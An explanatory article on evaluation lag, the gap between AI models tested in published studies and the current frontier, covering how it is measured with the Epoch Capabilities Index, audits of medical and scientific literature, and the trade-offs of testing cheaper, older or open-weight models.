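# Evaluation lag: why published tests of AI models trail current capabilities

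## What evaluation lag is and how it is measured

Evaluation lag is the gap between the AI model a study tested and the best model available on a stated date, which may be the day of the test or any later day. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and academic research moves more slowly. As a result, developers have often already replaced the models tested in new papers on what "AI" can do.

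*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented but typical case. A research team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, on clinical diagnosis, without worked examples, a reasoning mode, tools or web search. The team writes in the abstract of its 2026 paper that LLMs (large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the article reasonably concludes that no AI system can diagnose patients.

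Iacono (2026) argues in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that even if an experiment was sound, part of the problem is how its result is worded. If GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024, that stays true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" is a present-tense claim about a population that keeps changing. A class-level claim is a conclusion about "AI" or "LLMs" in general, drawn from tests of particular models. Lag does not by itself make such a claim false. The newest model might fail the same diagnosis test, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun old experiments on newer models.

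### Families, generations, tiers and snapshots

A model family is a developer's line of related models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A generation is a major version within a family, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. Developers also release smaller updates. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in succession.

A tier is a model's place in its developer's lineup at a given time. On 7 August 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 with two smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. A snapshot is one fixed, dated build, and several snapshots can share a name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. A reader told only that a team used "GPT-4o" cannot tell which snapshot it was.

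The configuration is everything testers set around the model: reasoning mode, tools, prompts, sampling settings and the harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and collects its answers. The developer's own product can also change which model answers. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an earlier Opus model answers the high-risk biology and cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. A team testing Fable 5.2 on biology questions may therefore record some answers from the older model.

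The frontier is the most capable model publicly or commercially available on a given date. Unreleased models do not count unless otherwise stated. Gringras and Salahshoor define it more precisely as the public model with the highest score on one index, described below. Iacono uses the word more loosely, for any recently released, high-capability general-purpose system. Under the strict definition, the frontier can temporarily move backwards. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the public then lost access to it until 1 July.

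### Five dates at which the clock can stop

Five dates matter for a study of an AI model. First, a developer releases the model. Researchers then test it (the evaluation date). They post a preprint, a version that referees have not yet approved. A journal later publishes the article. Finally, someone reads it, perhaps years later.

Lag can be measured on the date of evaluation, preprint, publication, or reading. On the evaluation date, it depends on which model the researchers chose or could get. By the preprint date, it has grown by the time they spent on analysis and writing, and by the publication date, it also includes the time for review and production. Lag at the reading date has no upper limit, since people can keep reading an article however many newer models are released.

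Fast publication cannot offset earlier delays. Iacono audited 40 papers, one of which appeared three days after its journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old by then. A recent preprint may also cover only old models, because the researchers may have started with an old one. A lag figure therefore means little unless its author states the date at which the count stops. The evaluation date would often be the most useful of the four dates, but many researchers leave it out.

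### Calendar age, generations behind and capability gap

The simplest measure is calendar age, the time from the tested model's release to the chosen date. Iacono uses the date a paper first appears and, if the paper covers several models, the release date of the newest. This understates the lag for papers whose main results come from an older model. Gringras and Salahshoor instead use the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the frontier model on the day of testing. By this measure, a study of the frontier model has no lag, however long that model has been out.

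The number of generations behind is how many newer major versions exist in the same model family. Anyone can work it out from public announcements. It adds information to calendar age because developers release models at different speeds. Iacono gives the example of two models released 200 days ago, one of which may have had a single successor since then and the other several.

Neither measure shows how much better the newer models are. For that one needs the capability gap, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability:

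gap at date t = ECI of the frontier model at t − ECI of the tested model

The tested model does not change, so its gap to the frontier at publication is the gap on the evaluation date plus whatever the frontier gained in between. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, a little over one point a month. At that rate, a year's wait for publication would leave the best model in the world about 14 points behind, and a model that was already 10 points behind when tested about 24 behind.

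### How the index works

No single test can compare models over several years, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that instead combines nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a common way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks.

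Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the range barely distinguish models.

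Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, because capability enters the formula only through C − D. Adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave every expected score the same, so a model at 150 is not "twice as capable" as one at 75. The size of one point is also arbitrary, because doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes would not change the scores either. Epoch AI fixes the zero point and the size of a point by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

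The same gap in ECI can change scores much more on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope (0.08), and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep one (0.21). A model at ECI 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. For a model 21 points lower, at ECI 129 (roughly the level of GPT-4o), the formula gives expected scores of about 21% and 3%.

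According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, 21 points is about four doublings.

### GPT-4o as a worked example

Suppose a team tested GPT-4o in the week of its release in May 2024, posted a preprint that December, and published the paper in August 2025. GPT-4o scores 128.8 in Epoch AI's table, the highest of any model when it was released.

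| Date | Best model and its ECI | Calendar age of GPT-4o | Generations behind | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (test) | GPT-4o, 128.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2024 (preprint) | o1, 142.7 | 7 months | 0 | 13.9 |
| August 2025 (publication) | GPT-5, 150.0 | 15 months | 1 | 21.2 |
| September 2026 (reading) | GPT-6 Astra, 167 | 28 months | 2 | 38.2 |
| November 2026 (reading) | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 30 months | 2 | about 45 |

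The team was not slow by academic standards, and it started with the best model available. But people reading its results in autumn 2026 were seeing the performance of a model about 40 points below the frontier.

The decimals are less reliable than the trend. Epoch AI refits the index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change without being retested. The 167 in the table comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, but Lee gives 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which would make the gap 37.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, scores 161.1 in one edition of the index and 162 in another.

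The last row needs more caution because its two scores may not be strictly comparable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, while the 128.8 for GPT-4o comes from a table of early September. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

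The new method's formula does not predict a perfect score for any finite capability, so Epoch AI treats 100% as 99.9% before fitting the model. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on the value used in place of 100%. This matters most for the most capable models, which often get perfect scores and which determine the frontier term of the gap.

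### What a general score can miss

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it aims to measure broad ability, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A study of a model built to read X-rays could therefore show a large capability gap even if no general model read them better.

Strong general models also perform unevenly across fields. Lee reports scores by field, with GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general score, 164, but scores 167 in software engineering. Someone who tested Astra on programming in September 2026 was using the frontier model on the general index, but it was 3 points behind the frontier on the software engineering index. Where a field has its own index, the gap should be measured on that index.

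Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If so, the model tested in an open-weight study may be further behind the best commercial systems than the measured gap suggests.

### Where the three measures part ways

Release dates are a poor guide to capability, even within one company. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day, and Epoch AI scores them at 150.0, 145.9 and 141.1. If a team had tested GPT-5 nano that day, the model would have had a calendar age of zero and belonged to OpenAI's newest generation, but its capability gap to GPT-5 would have been 8.9 points.

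The difference can be larger between models from different companies. Mistral AI's Mistral Medium 3.5, released on 28 April 2026, scored 142.5, almost the same as OpenAI's o1 from sixteen months before. GPT-5.5 Pro, released five days before the Mistral model, scored 161.7. A study of the Mistral model on its release day would already have been about 19 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

Counting model versions can overstate or understate evaluation lag. GPT-5.1 came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 149.6 on this index, which was no improvement. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.3 points higher than the June version but kept the same name. In the GPT-4o example, the gap had grown by nearly 14 points when o1 arrived, but the count of generations stayed at zero because OpenAI had named its first reasoning models as a separate series.

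An older model can also remain the best one. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and scored 162.5. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July with 161.1, and Claude Opus 5 later that month with 161.6. A team that tested Fable 5 at the end of August was using a model almost twelve weeks old, and two companies had released newer ones, but its capability gap was still zero. The order of the three models is uncertain, however, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and the intervals for the two later models cover most of the same range. A gap of one or two points is best treated as no gap, but GPT-4o's 21-point gap when GPT-5 arrived is far too large to be noise.

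## Why studies test old models: slow research or model choice

A study may report on an old model because the model aged while the researchers ran the study and waited for a journal to publish it, or because it was already old when they chose it. These causes call for different remedies. Faster journals would barely help if teams start with two-year-old models. If a trial takes two years, its results will describe an old model even when the team started with the newest one.

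Many studies combine both causes. Three dates are enough to split the lag:

age at publication = (date of choice − release date) + (publication date − date of choice)

The part before the plus sign comes from choice and the part after it from duration. The date when the team chose the model is the hardest to find. For a clinical trial, the public registry may show it, because teams normally register a trial before they enrol anyone. For other studies, the test date is a partial substitute, since any lag after the test is duration.

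Two studies show how long publication can take after testing. Both teams tried LLMs on risk-of-bias assessment, which means judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its result. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 between 11 March and 19 May 2025. All four models were recent at the time, but the article came out on 28 March 2026, ten months after testing ended and more than seven months after the release of GPT-5. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, finished their study on 28 February 2025 and published it almost nineteen months later, on 25 September 2026.

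Publication delays cannot fully explain why studies test old models. Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of papers that tested AI models and compared the tested models with the frontier. Among papers that state a test date, the median gap was already 3.52 points on that date. This gap reflects both the researchers' choice of models and any time that passed between choosing and testing them. Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know why researchers picked those models.

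### A map of 11,628 medical records

The most direct attempt to separate slow research from model choice comes from medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 records on generative language models from January 2023 to June 2026, taken from PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles. Only 84 were randomised controlled trials, which assign the treatment under test to participants at random.

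A program searched each title and abstract for the names of 53 model families, and the authors could calculate a lag for 5,775 records. They measured it in quarters of a year:

lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest release in any family the record names

"Newest" here means the newest release available when the paper appeared, whichever version the team had used. The authors illustrate their method with a randomised trial from the second quarter of 2026 that names GPT-4. The last GPT-4 release in their table is GPT-4.1, from the second quarter of 2025, so the rule gives a lag of four quarters. The true lag would be eight quarters if the team used GPT-4o and thirteen if it used the original GPT-4. The authors chose this generous rule to avoid exaggerating the lag.

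Even so, the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026, or from about four months to eighteen. It grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter on average. If every study had used the earliest release in each family it names, the lag would have grown about twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter.

The final figure of 6.08 is probably a little too high by the authors' own rule, because their table of releases stops at the end of 2025. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but a paper from that quarter on GPT-5.5 would still get a lag of two quarters.

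### How far researchers moved to newer models

Some of the growth in mean lag would have happened even if researchers' habits had stayed the same. The table lists no GPT-3.5 release after the first quarter of 2023, so the lag of papers on GPT-3.5 grows by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore estimated how the mean lag would have changed if the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023, and compared the actual trend with that estimate.

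Suppose half of all papers in 2023 named GPT-3.5 and half named GPT-4. By early 2026, papers on GPT-3.5 have a lag of twelve quarters and papers on GPT-4 a lag of three. If the mix had stayed the same, the mean lag would be 7.5 quarters. If only a fifth of papers now name GPT-3.5 and the rest name GPT-4, the mean is 4.8 quarters. The difference of 2.7 quarters comes from researchers moving to the newer family.

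In the real data, the frozen mix would have pushed the mean lag up by 0.753 quarters per quarter, to 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The authors compare the two rates of growth:

share offset = 1 − (actual growth ÷ growth with the mix frozen) = 1 − (0.329 ÷ 0.753) ≈ 56%

A result of 0% would mean that researchers had not changed the families they study, and 100% would mean that they had switched fast enough to keep the lag constant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 65%. The estimate rises to 65% if the baseline is the first quarter of 2023 instead of the whole year.

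Continued work on obsolete systems does not fully explain the growth in the lag. The lag still grew by 0.299 quarters per quarter when BERT and other early language models were excluded. Among papers naming a model family with at least one release since the start of 2024, it grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter.

Medical researchers switched to newer models, but at little more than half the pace needed to keep up. This does not show whether slow research or their choice of older models held them back, because the calculation uses publication dates rather than test dates. A 2026 paper on GPT-3.5 might report a test run in 2023 or one run the month before publication.

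### Randomised trials and other study designs

If studies lag because research takes a long time, slow kinds of research should test older models than fast kinds, and at first sight they do. The median randomised trial named a model family whose newest release was seven quarters old, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than those in a mixed reference group of other empirical studies, while preprints tested models 1.13 quarters newer. Observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without assigning treatments, did not clearly differ from the reference group.

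The figure of 4.62 quarters depends on comparing medians. When the authors compared means instead, the difference shrank to 1.57 quarters and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is likely because the trials fall into two clusters, one naming old models and the other recent ones. When a little over half of the trials are in the old cluster, the median falls there, but the recent cluster still pulls the mean down.

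Those clusters are central to the paper's argument. A model family counts as "discontinued" if its last release came before 2024 and "actively developed" otherwise. Of the randomised trials that named a datable model, 62% named only discontinued families, compared with 16% of preprints and 25% of comparative evaluations, which test systems against each other. Much of this comes from one family, GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, which the program found in 2,070 records, with a median lag of eight quarters. The median lag for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini was one quarter.

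Bin Tareaf and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only studies that named an actively developed family. The difference between randomised trials and the reference group fell to 0.02 quarters (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55), and preprints no longer stood out either. They conclude that trials lag mainly because of the models their teams choose, rather than the length of the research. They acknowledge that only 22 randomised trials remained in this comparison, so it could have missed some effect of duration.

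### Why this comparison cannot settle the matter

The small sample is not the only problem. Consider two invented trials of GPT-3.5 that appear in the same quarter:

| | Slow trial | Quick trial |
|---|---|---|
| Team picks GPT-3.5 | First quarter of 2023 | First quarter of 2025 |
| Age of the model when picked | 0 quarters | 8 quarters |
| Time from choice to publication | 9 quarters | 1 quarter |
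| Publication | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Lag in the medical map | 9 quarters | 9 quarters |
| Status of the family | Discontinued | Discontinued |

The slow team picked a new model, so all of its lag comes from duration. Nearly all of the quick team's lag comes from choice, because the model it picked was already two years old. The two trials look identical in the medical map, and the restriction to active families removes both. That restriction therefore excludes trials whose model became obsolete while they ran, which are the trials most likely to show an effect of duration.

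Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the restriction does not select on the outcome because "active" describes a model family, not a particular study. But a family's status is closely linked to the lag. Most of the long lags come from discontinued families, and a slow trial is more likely than a quick one to end up with a discontinued family, even if both start with the newest model.

The 22 remaining trials cannot show an effect of duration either, because of the rule for dating models. Suppose a slow team picked the original GPT-4 in early 2023, and a quick team picked GPT-4.1 when it came out in the second quarter of 2025. If both published in that quarter, the rule would date both models to GPT-4.1 and give both trials a lag of zero, although the slow team's model was nine quarters old. Any two papers that name the same model family and appear in the same quarter get the same lag, however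 long the research took. A near-zero difference in lag between slow and quick trials is therefore unsurprising, even if trials are very slow. Half of the 22 trials name GPT-4, which had several releases over two years.

The labels are also uncertain. The program treats the word "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, so a trial of ChatGPT running GPT-4o would count as a study of a discontinued family if its abstract gave only the product name. The search pattern for GPT-4, as printed, also misses the spelling "ChatGPT-4", so the program would treat that as GPT-3.5 too. These errors could affect many papers. Of the 810 papers from 2025 that Gringras and Salahshoor assigned to GPT-3.5 or an earlier model, only 174 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others said "ChatGPT" without a version.

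Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only 50% of randomised trials gave a model version, an access date or a similar detail, compared with 77% of preprints and 83% of comparative evaluations. Their program read only titles and abstracts, and some trials may give the version in the full text, so they go too far in inferring that nobody can link half of the randomised evidence to a definite model version. However, even a stated version can cover several snapshots, as Zhang (2026) points out for GPT-4 in *Same Name, Moving Target*.

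The authors estimate that a randomised trial takes one to two years, or four to eight quarters, from design to publication. The median trial had a lag of seven quarters, so the duration of trials could account for more than half of the typical lag and possibly all of it.

Some teams must still have chosen to test old models. If a trial appeared in mid-2026 after two years of work, its team designed it in mid-2024, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. If that team did test GPT-3.5, it picked a model that was already out of date.

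Researchers could check by hand why the 58 randomised trials with a measurable lag tested old models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues have published the PubMed number of every record, so researchers could look up each trial's registry entry and compare the planned model with those available at registration. If most teams had planned to use a current model, the time the research took would be the main cause of the lag.

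### Do researchers now abandon models sooner?

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks how the use of each model rises and falls. It covers 62 models and 108,514 papers that cite them, across all fields and up to the end of 2025. An LLM sorted the citations into background mentions and actual use in the research, and about a fifth of the papers were classed as using a model they cited.

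Trišović then fitted a curve to the number of papers using each model per year. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models released in 2019 and 1.5 years after release for those released in 2023. On average, with each later release year, the time to the peak fell by 27% and the period in which use stayed above half of its peak fell by 23%.

These times run from a model's release to the publication of the papers using it, so they include both the model's age when researchers chose it and the time they took to do the research and publish it. Taken at face value, the fall in these times suggests that researchers' choices have changed. If they had always chosen models of the same age, research and publishing would have had to become more than twice as fast to explain the fall. Trišović notes that the cause cannot be identified from the data.

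A shorter time to peak use can coexist with the growing lag in medicine, because use of a model may peak early and then decline slowly, with papers on it still appearing years later. The two studies also cover largely different models. Trišović's list includes GPT-4 and LLaMA but not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and most of its models have openly available weights.

#### The bias from models still on the rise

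A model's peak is visible only after its use has started to fall. Trišović therefore left out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose each year's releases include one model that peaks after one year and another that peaks after five. By the end of 2025, both peaks would be visible for the 2019 models, and their average time to peak would be three years. Only the early peak would be visible for the 2023 models, so their average would be one year. The time to peak would seem to have shrunk by two-thirds, even though the true average was still three years.

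Trišović classed only three models as still rising, and only one of them came from 2023, so their exclusion alone probably explains little. Limiting the analysis to models with at least three years of data reduced the annual fall in time to peak from 27% to 23.5%, and requiring four years reduced it to 17.9%. Trišović argues that the effect would have dropped close to zero if it were merely a product of missing data, but about a third of it did disappear under the four-year requirement. The result also held with a more flexible curve and when each series of related models counted only once.

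None of these checks fully deals with another weakness. More recent models have fewer years of data, and in every release year the estimated peak falls close to the middle of the period covered:

| Release year | Years of data | Middle of the period (years after release) | Estimated peak (years after release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
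| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The method accepts a peak only if it lies within the observed period. For a 2023 model, that rules out any peak later than about two and a half years after release. If yearly counts were noisy and had no clear peak, the estimates would tend to land near the middle of the period, so shorter periods would give earlier estimates. Requiring a minimum number of years does not solve this, because older models still have longer records. A fairer test would compare all models over the same number of years after release.

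The 2023 figure is the least reliable of the five, because Trišović had only three yearly data points per model and advises caution. Researchers may well be moving on from models sooner than they used to, but the drop from 4.0 years to 1.5 probably overstates the change.

### Practical reasons for keeping an old model

Publication dates can show a delay, but not why a team picked a model or kept using it. None of these studies involved asking researchers why they made their choices, so most explanations are conjecture, even when plausible.

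Fixed protocols have the clearest rationale, because in a randomised trial of an AI tool, the model is part of the treatment. If the team replaces it halfway through, early and late participants receive different treatments, and the average result may describe neither model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest planning trials so that the model can be replaced, but the team would then be testing a way of using AI and could conclude less about any single model.

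Ethics approval could have a similar effect. Bin Tareaf and colleagues list it among the steps that slow trials, along with protocol writing, recruitment, follow-up and peer review. A team that wants to change its model might need the ethics committee to approve an amendment, and might decide the delay isn't worth it. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

Researchers who plan a study in advance can sometimes still include newer models. Nyrhi and colleagues preregistered their study (publicly recorded their plan beforehand) and date its start to 11 March 2025, yet the models they report testing include o3, which OpenAI released in the second quarter of that year. Adding a new model may have been easier because the study involved no patients receiving treatment.

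Comparability matters mainly when a team first picks its model. Researchers who want to extend an earlier result on GPT-4 have good reason to use GPT-4 again. If they used only a newer model, they could not tell whether a different result came from the new task or the new model. Testing both models avoids this problem but takes more work.

Teams may also stay with an old model because they wrote their prompts and scoring software around its behaviour and would have to check all of it again after switching. Trišović argues that this burden is heaviest for researchers in the social sciences and humanities and at lower-income institutions, but the study counted citations and did not measure the burden. Price and access may also influence the choice.

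## Choosing between flagship, cheaper, free and open-weight models

A team that avoids old models still has to choose among the current ones. A developer may offer a flagship (the most capable model in its range), smaller and cheaper versions, and a free product that could run on any of them. Other developers offer open-weight models. The right choice depends on what the team wants to find out.

| What the team wants to know | Model to test | What the result leaves open |
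|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | The flagship at the frontier | What most people receive |
| What most users receive | The free or default product, used as the public uses it | Whether a better model would succeed |
| Whether to buy a tool | The model and settings the supplier will deploy | How other products would do |
| Something other researchers can repeat | An open-weight model, with a saved copy of the weights | What the best closed models can do |

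If a free chatbot gets a third of tax questions wrong, its users should be warned, but the result does not show that AI cannot answer tax questions, since a paid model may get them right. Conversely, if a flagship model gets nearly every question right, people on the free version may trust answers that come from a weaker model. An accountancy firm choosing an assistant should rely on either result only if the supplier's product runs on the same model as the one tested, with the same settings.

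The difference between tiers can equal several months of progress. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, GPT-5.4 mini is 7.4 points below GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 nano is 9.9 points below it. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about six months of progress for mini and eight for nano. GPT-5.4 mini came out in March 2026 and scored slightly below GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from seven months earlier.

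Some cheaper models are much closer to their flagships. Gemini 3 Flash is 2.5 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 2.7 points below Claude Opus 4.6. A flagship can also be well behind the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship in August 2025, scored 144.7, while GPT-5 mini, released two days later, scored 145.6. A team that wants to know what AI can do should therefore compare flagships across companies before picking one.

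### How far tested models fall below their siblings

Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure how much capability researchers give up by testing a lower tier. They looked for papers where the tested model had a stronger "sibling", meaning a model that met all of these conditions:

- it belonged to the same model family
- it had a higher ECI
- it was already available when the team ran its test
- its release date was within 90 days of the tested model's

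They then calculated:

tier gap = ECI of the strongest sibling − ECI of the tested model

They found 4,014 such papers. The median tier gap was 12.63 points, slightly more than the 12 points they treat as typical between major generations.

A paper enters the sample only if a stronger model in the same family exists, so the gap is positive by construction and only its size is a finding. If 99 teams tested a flagship and one tested a smaller version, the 99 papers would drop out and the median gap would be the remaining paper's gap. Gringras and Salahshoor's statistical test rejects a gap of zero with overwhelming confidence, but they acknowledge that this result was almost inevitable.

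#### One pair of models sets the median

The size of the median gap also depends on a single pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers (64%), the tested model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and its stronger sibling was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which gives a gap of 12.63 points. Because more than half the papers have this same gap, it is the median regardless of the gaps in the other 1,426.

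The audit's dates for this pair of models are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval its rule allows. OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as 14 March 2023, one day earlier than the audit does, which would make the interval 91 days and disqualify the pair. When Gringras and Salahshoor moved GPT-4's date back one day, the median fell to 8.54 points.

The sample shrank only from 4,014 papers to 3,965, so nearly all the GPT-3.5 papers must have matched with a different stronger model from the same family. That model was most likely the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, because Epoch AI scores it 4.2 points below the March snapshot and the median fell by 4.1 points. If so, the corrected figure still mostly describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

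These two models are also a poor example of tiers, since most people would call them different generations. Many of the papers identify the tested model only as "ChatGPT", so the exact model is a guess.

The median stayed at 12.63 whether teams were assumed to have tested their models on the day of publication or a year before. The same pair dominated the sample each time, so the unchanged median is less reassuring than it looks. When the ECI was replaced with another general index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median gap was zero. The analysis could not determine whether this came from tied scores or from differences in how the two indexes list models.

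The audit therefore shows that thousands of papers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available, but it does not reliably show how much lower a lower-tier model typically scores. The differences within recent families, about 2.5 to 10 points, are a better guide for a team choosing a model now.

### What it costs to test the best model

Cost may be one reason to test a cheaper model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks). For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used (the short pieces of text by which developers charge) by the price per token at the time.

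The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can be true because the best models use far more tokens. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as many, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

Costs vary enormously between benchmarks. The median cost of a GPQA-Diamond run was about eight cents among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, while some SWE-bench Verified runs cost thousands of dollars. Gundlach and colleagues also report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Repeating each question several times, or comparing several models, multiplies these costs.

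A team with a fixed budget can fall further behind the best models each year. On GPQA-Diamond, scores for models below a given price have levelled off, while the best scores overall have kept rising. When Gundlach and colleagues controlled for cost, the rate of progress among models offering the best score for their price fell by about half. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering.

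The estimate of one half depends on the choice of models. Among the seven models that set a new GPQA-Diamond record, controlling for cost made no difference to the rate. The software estimates are also weak, because they rest on 21 prices for 19 models and are consistent with no fall in the cost of a given score.

On the mathematics benchmark, a model costing $0.10 per run reached about the same score as a $1.00 model from three months earlier. A team that only needs a certain level of ability could wait and pay a tenth of the price. Waiting does not help a team that wants to know what the best model can do, because the best model will have changed by then.

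A cheap model can also be the right choice when it is a research tool rather than the subject of the study. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to sort the 112,303 records for their audit but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that cost about 7% as much per token. The model only needed to label papers correctly, which they checked by comparing a sample of its labels with those of human coders.

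They also proposed an affordable frontier, defined as the strongest model whose price per token is at most ten times that of the cheapest basic model on the same date. Comparing tested models with this frontier would show how much of the lag remains when the most expensive models are excluded. They did not run the comparison, because it needs the price of every model on every test date since 2022.

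### When a team cannot get the model it wants

Some models are unavailable at any price. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which it dates to May 2026, as unreleased and without an ECI score. Access can also stop after launch, as it did for several weeks with Claude Fable 5. A team that depends on one new model may have to delay its study or use an older model.

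Safeguards create a different problem, because a team may have access to a model by name but not to all its abilities. Suppose a team puts 100 biology questions to Claude Fable 5.2 and the safeguards divert 30 of them to an older Opus model. If Fable answers 90% of its 70 questions correctly and the older model answers 60% of the other 30, the team will record:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

That figure is right for members of the public, who would get the same mixture of answers, but it understates Fable's own ability if Fable would also have got 90% of the diverted questions right. The public score also won't describe what approved users can do if the developer gives them a version with fewer blocks. The same problem arises when a safeguard produces a refusal instead of a weaker answer, because a team that counts refusals as errors is measuring the product's rules together with the model's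 knowledge.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers can repeat a test most faithfully on an open-weight model. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone who has saved the weights can run the same model years later. However, open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed models. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one and 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points).

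To calculate the delay in months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

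That rule is generous, since a model can count as caught up while its estimated score is still lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the delay rose to six months. That figure is more consistent with the 8-point gap, which equals about seven months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

The delay also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

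Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models because, according to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. However, its comparison may exaggerate the gap, because people often run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

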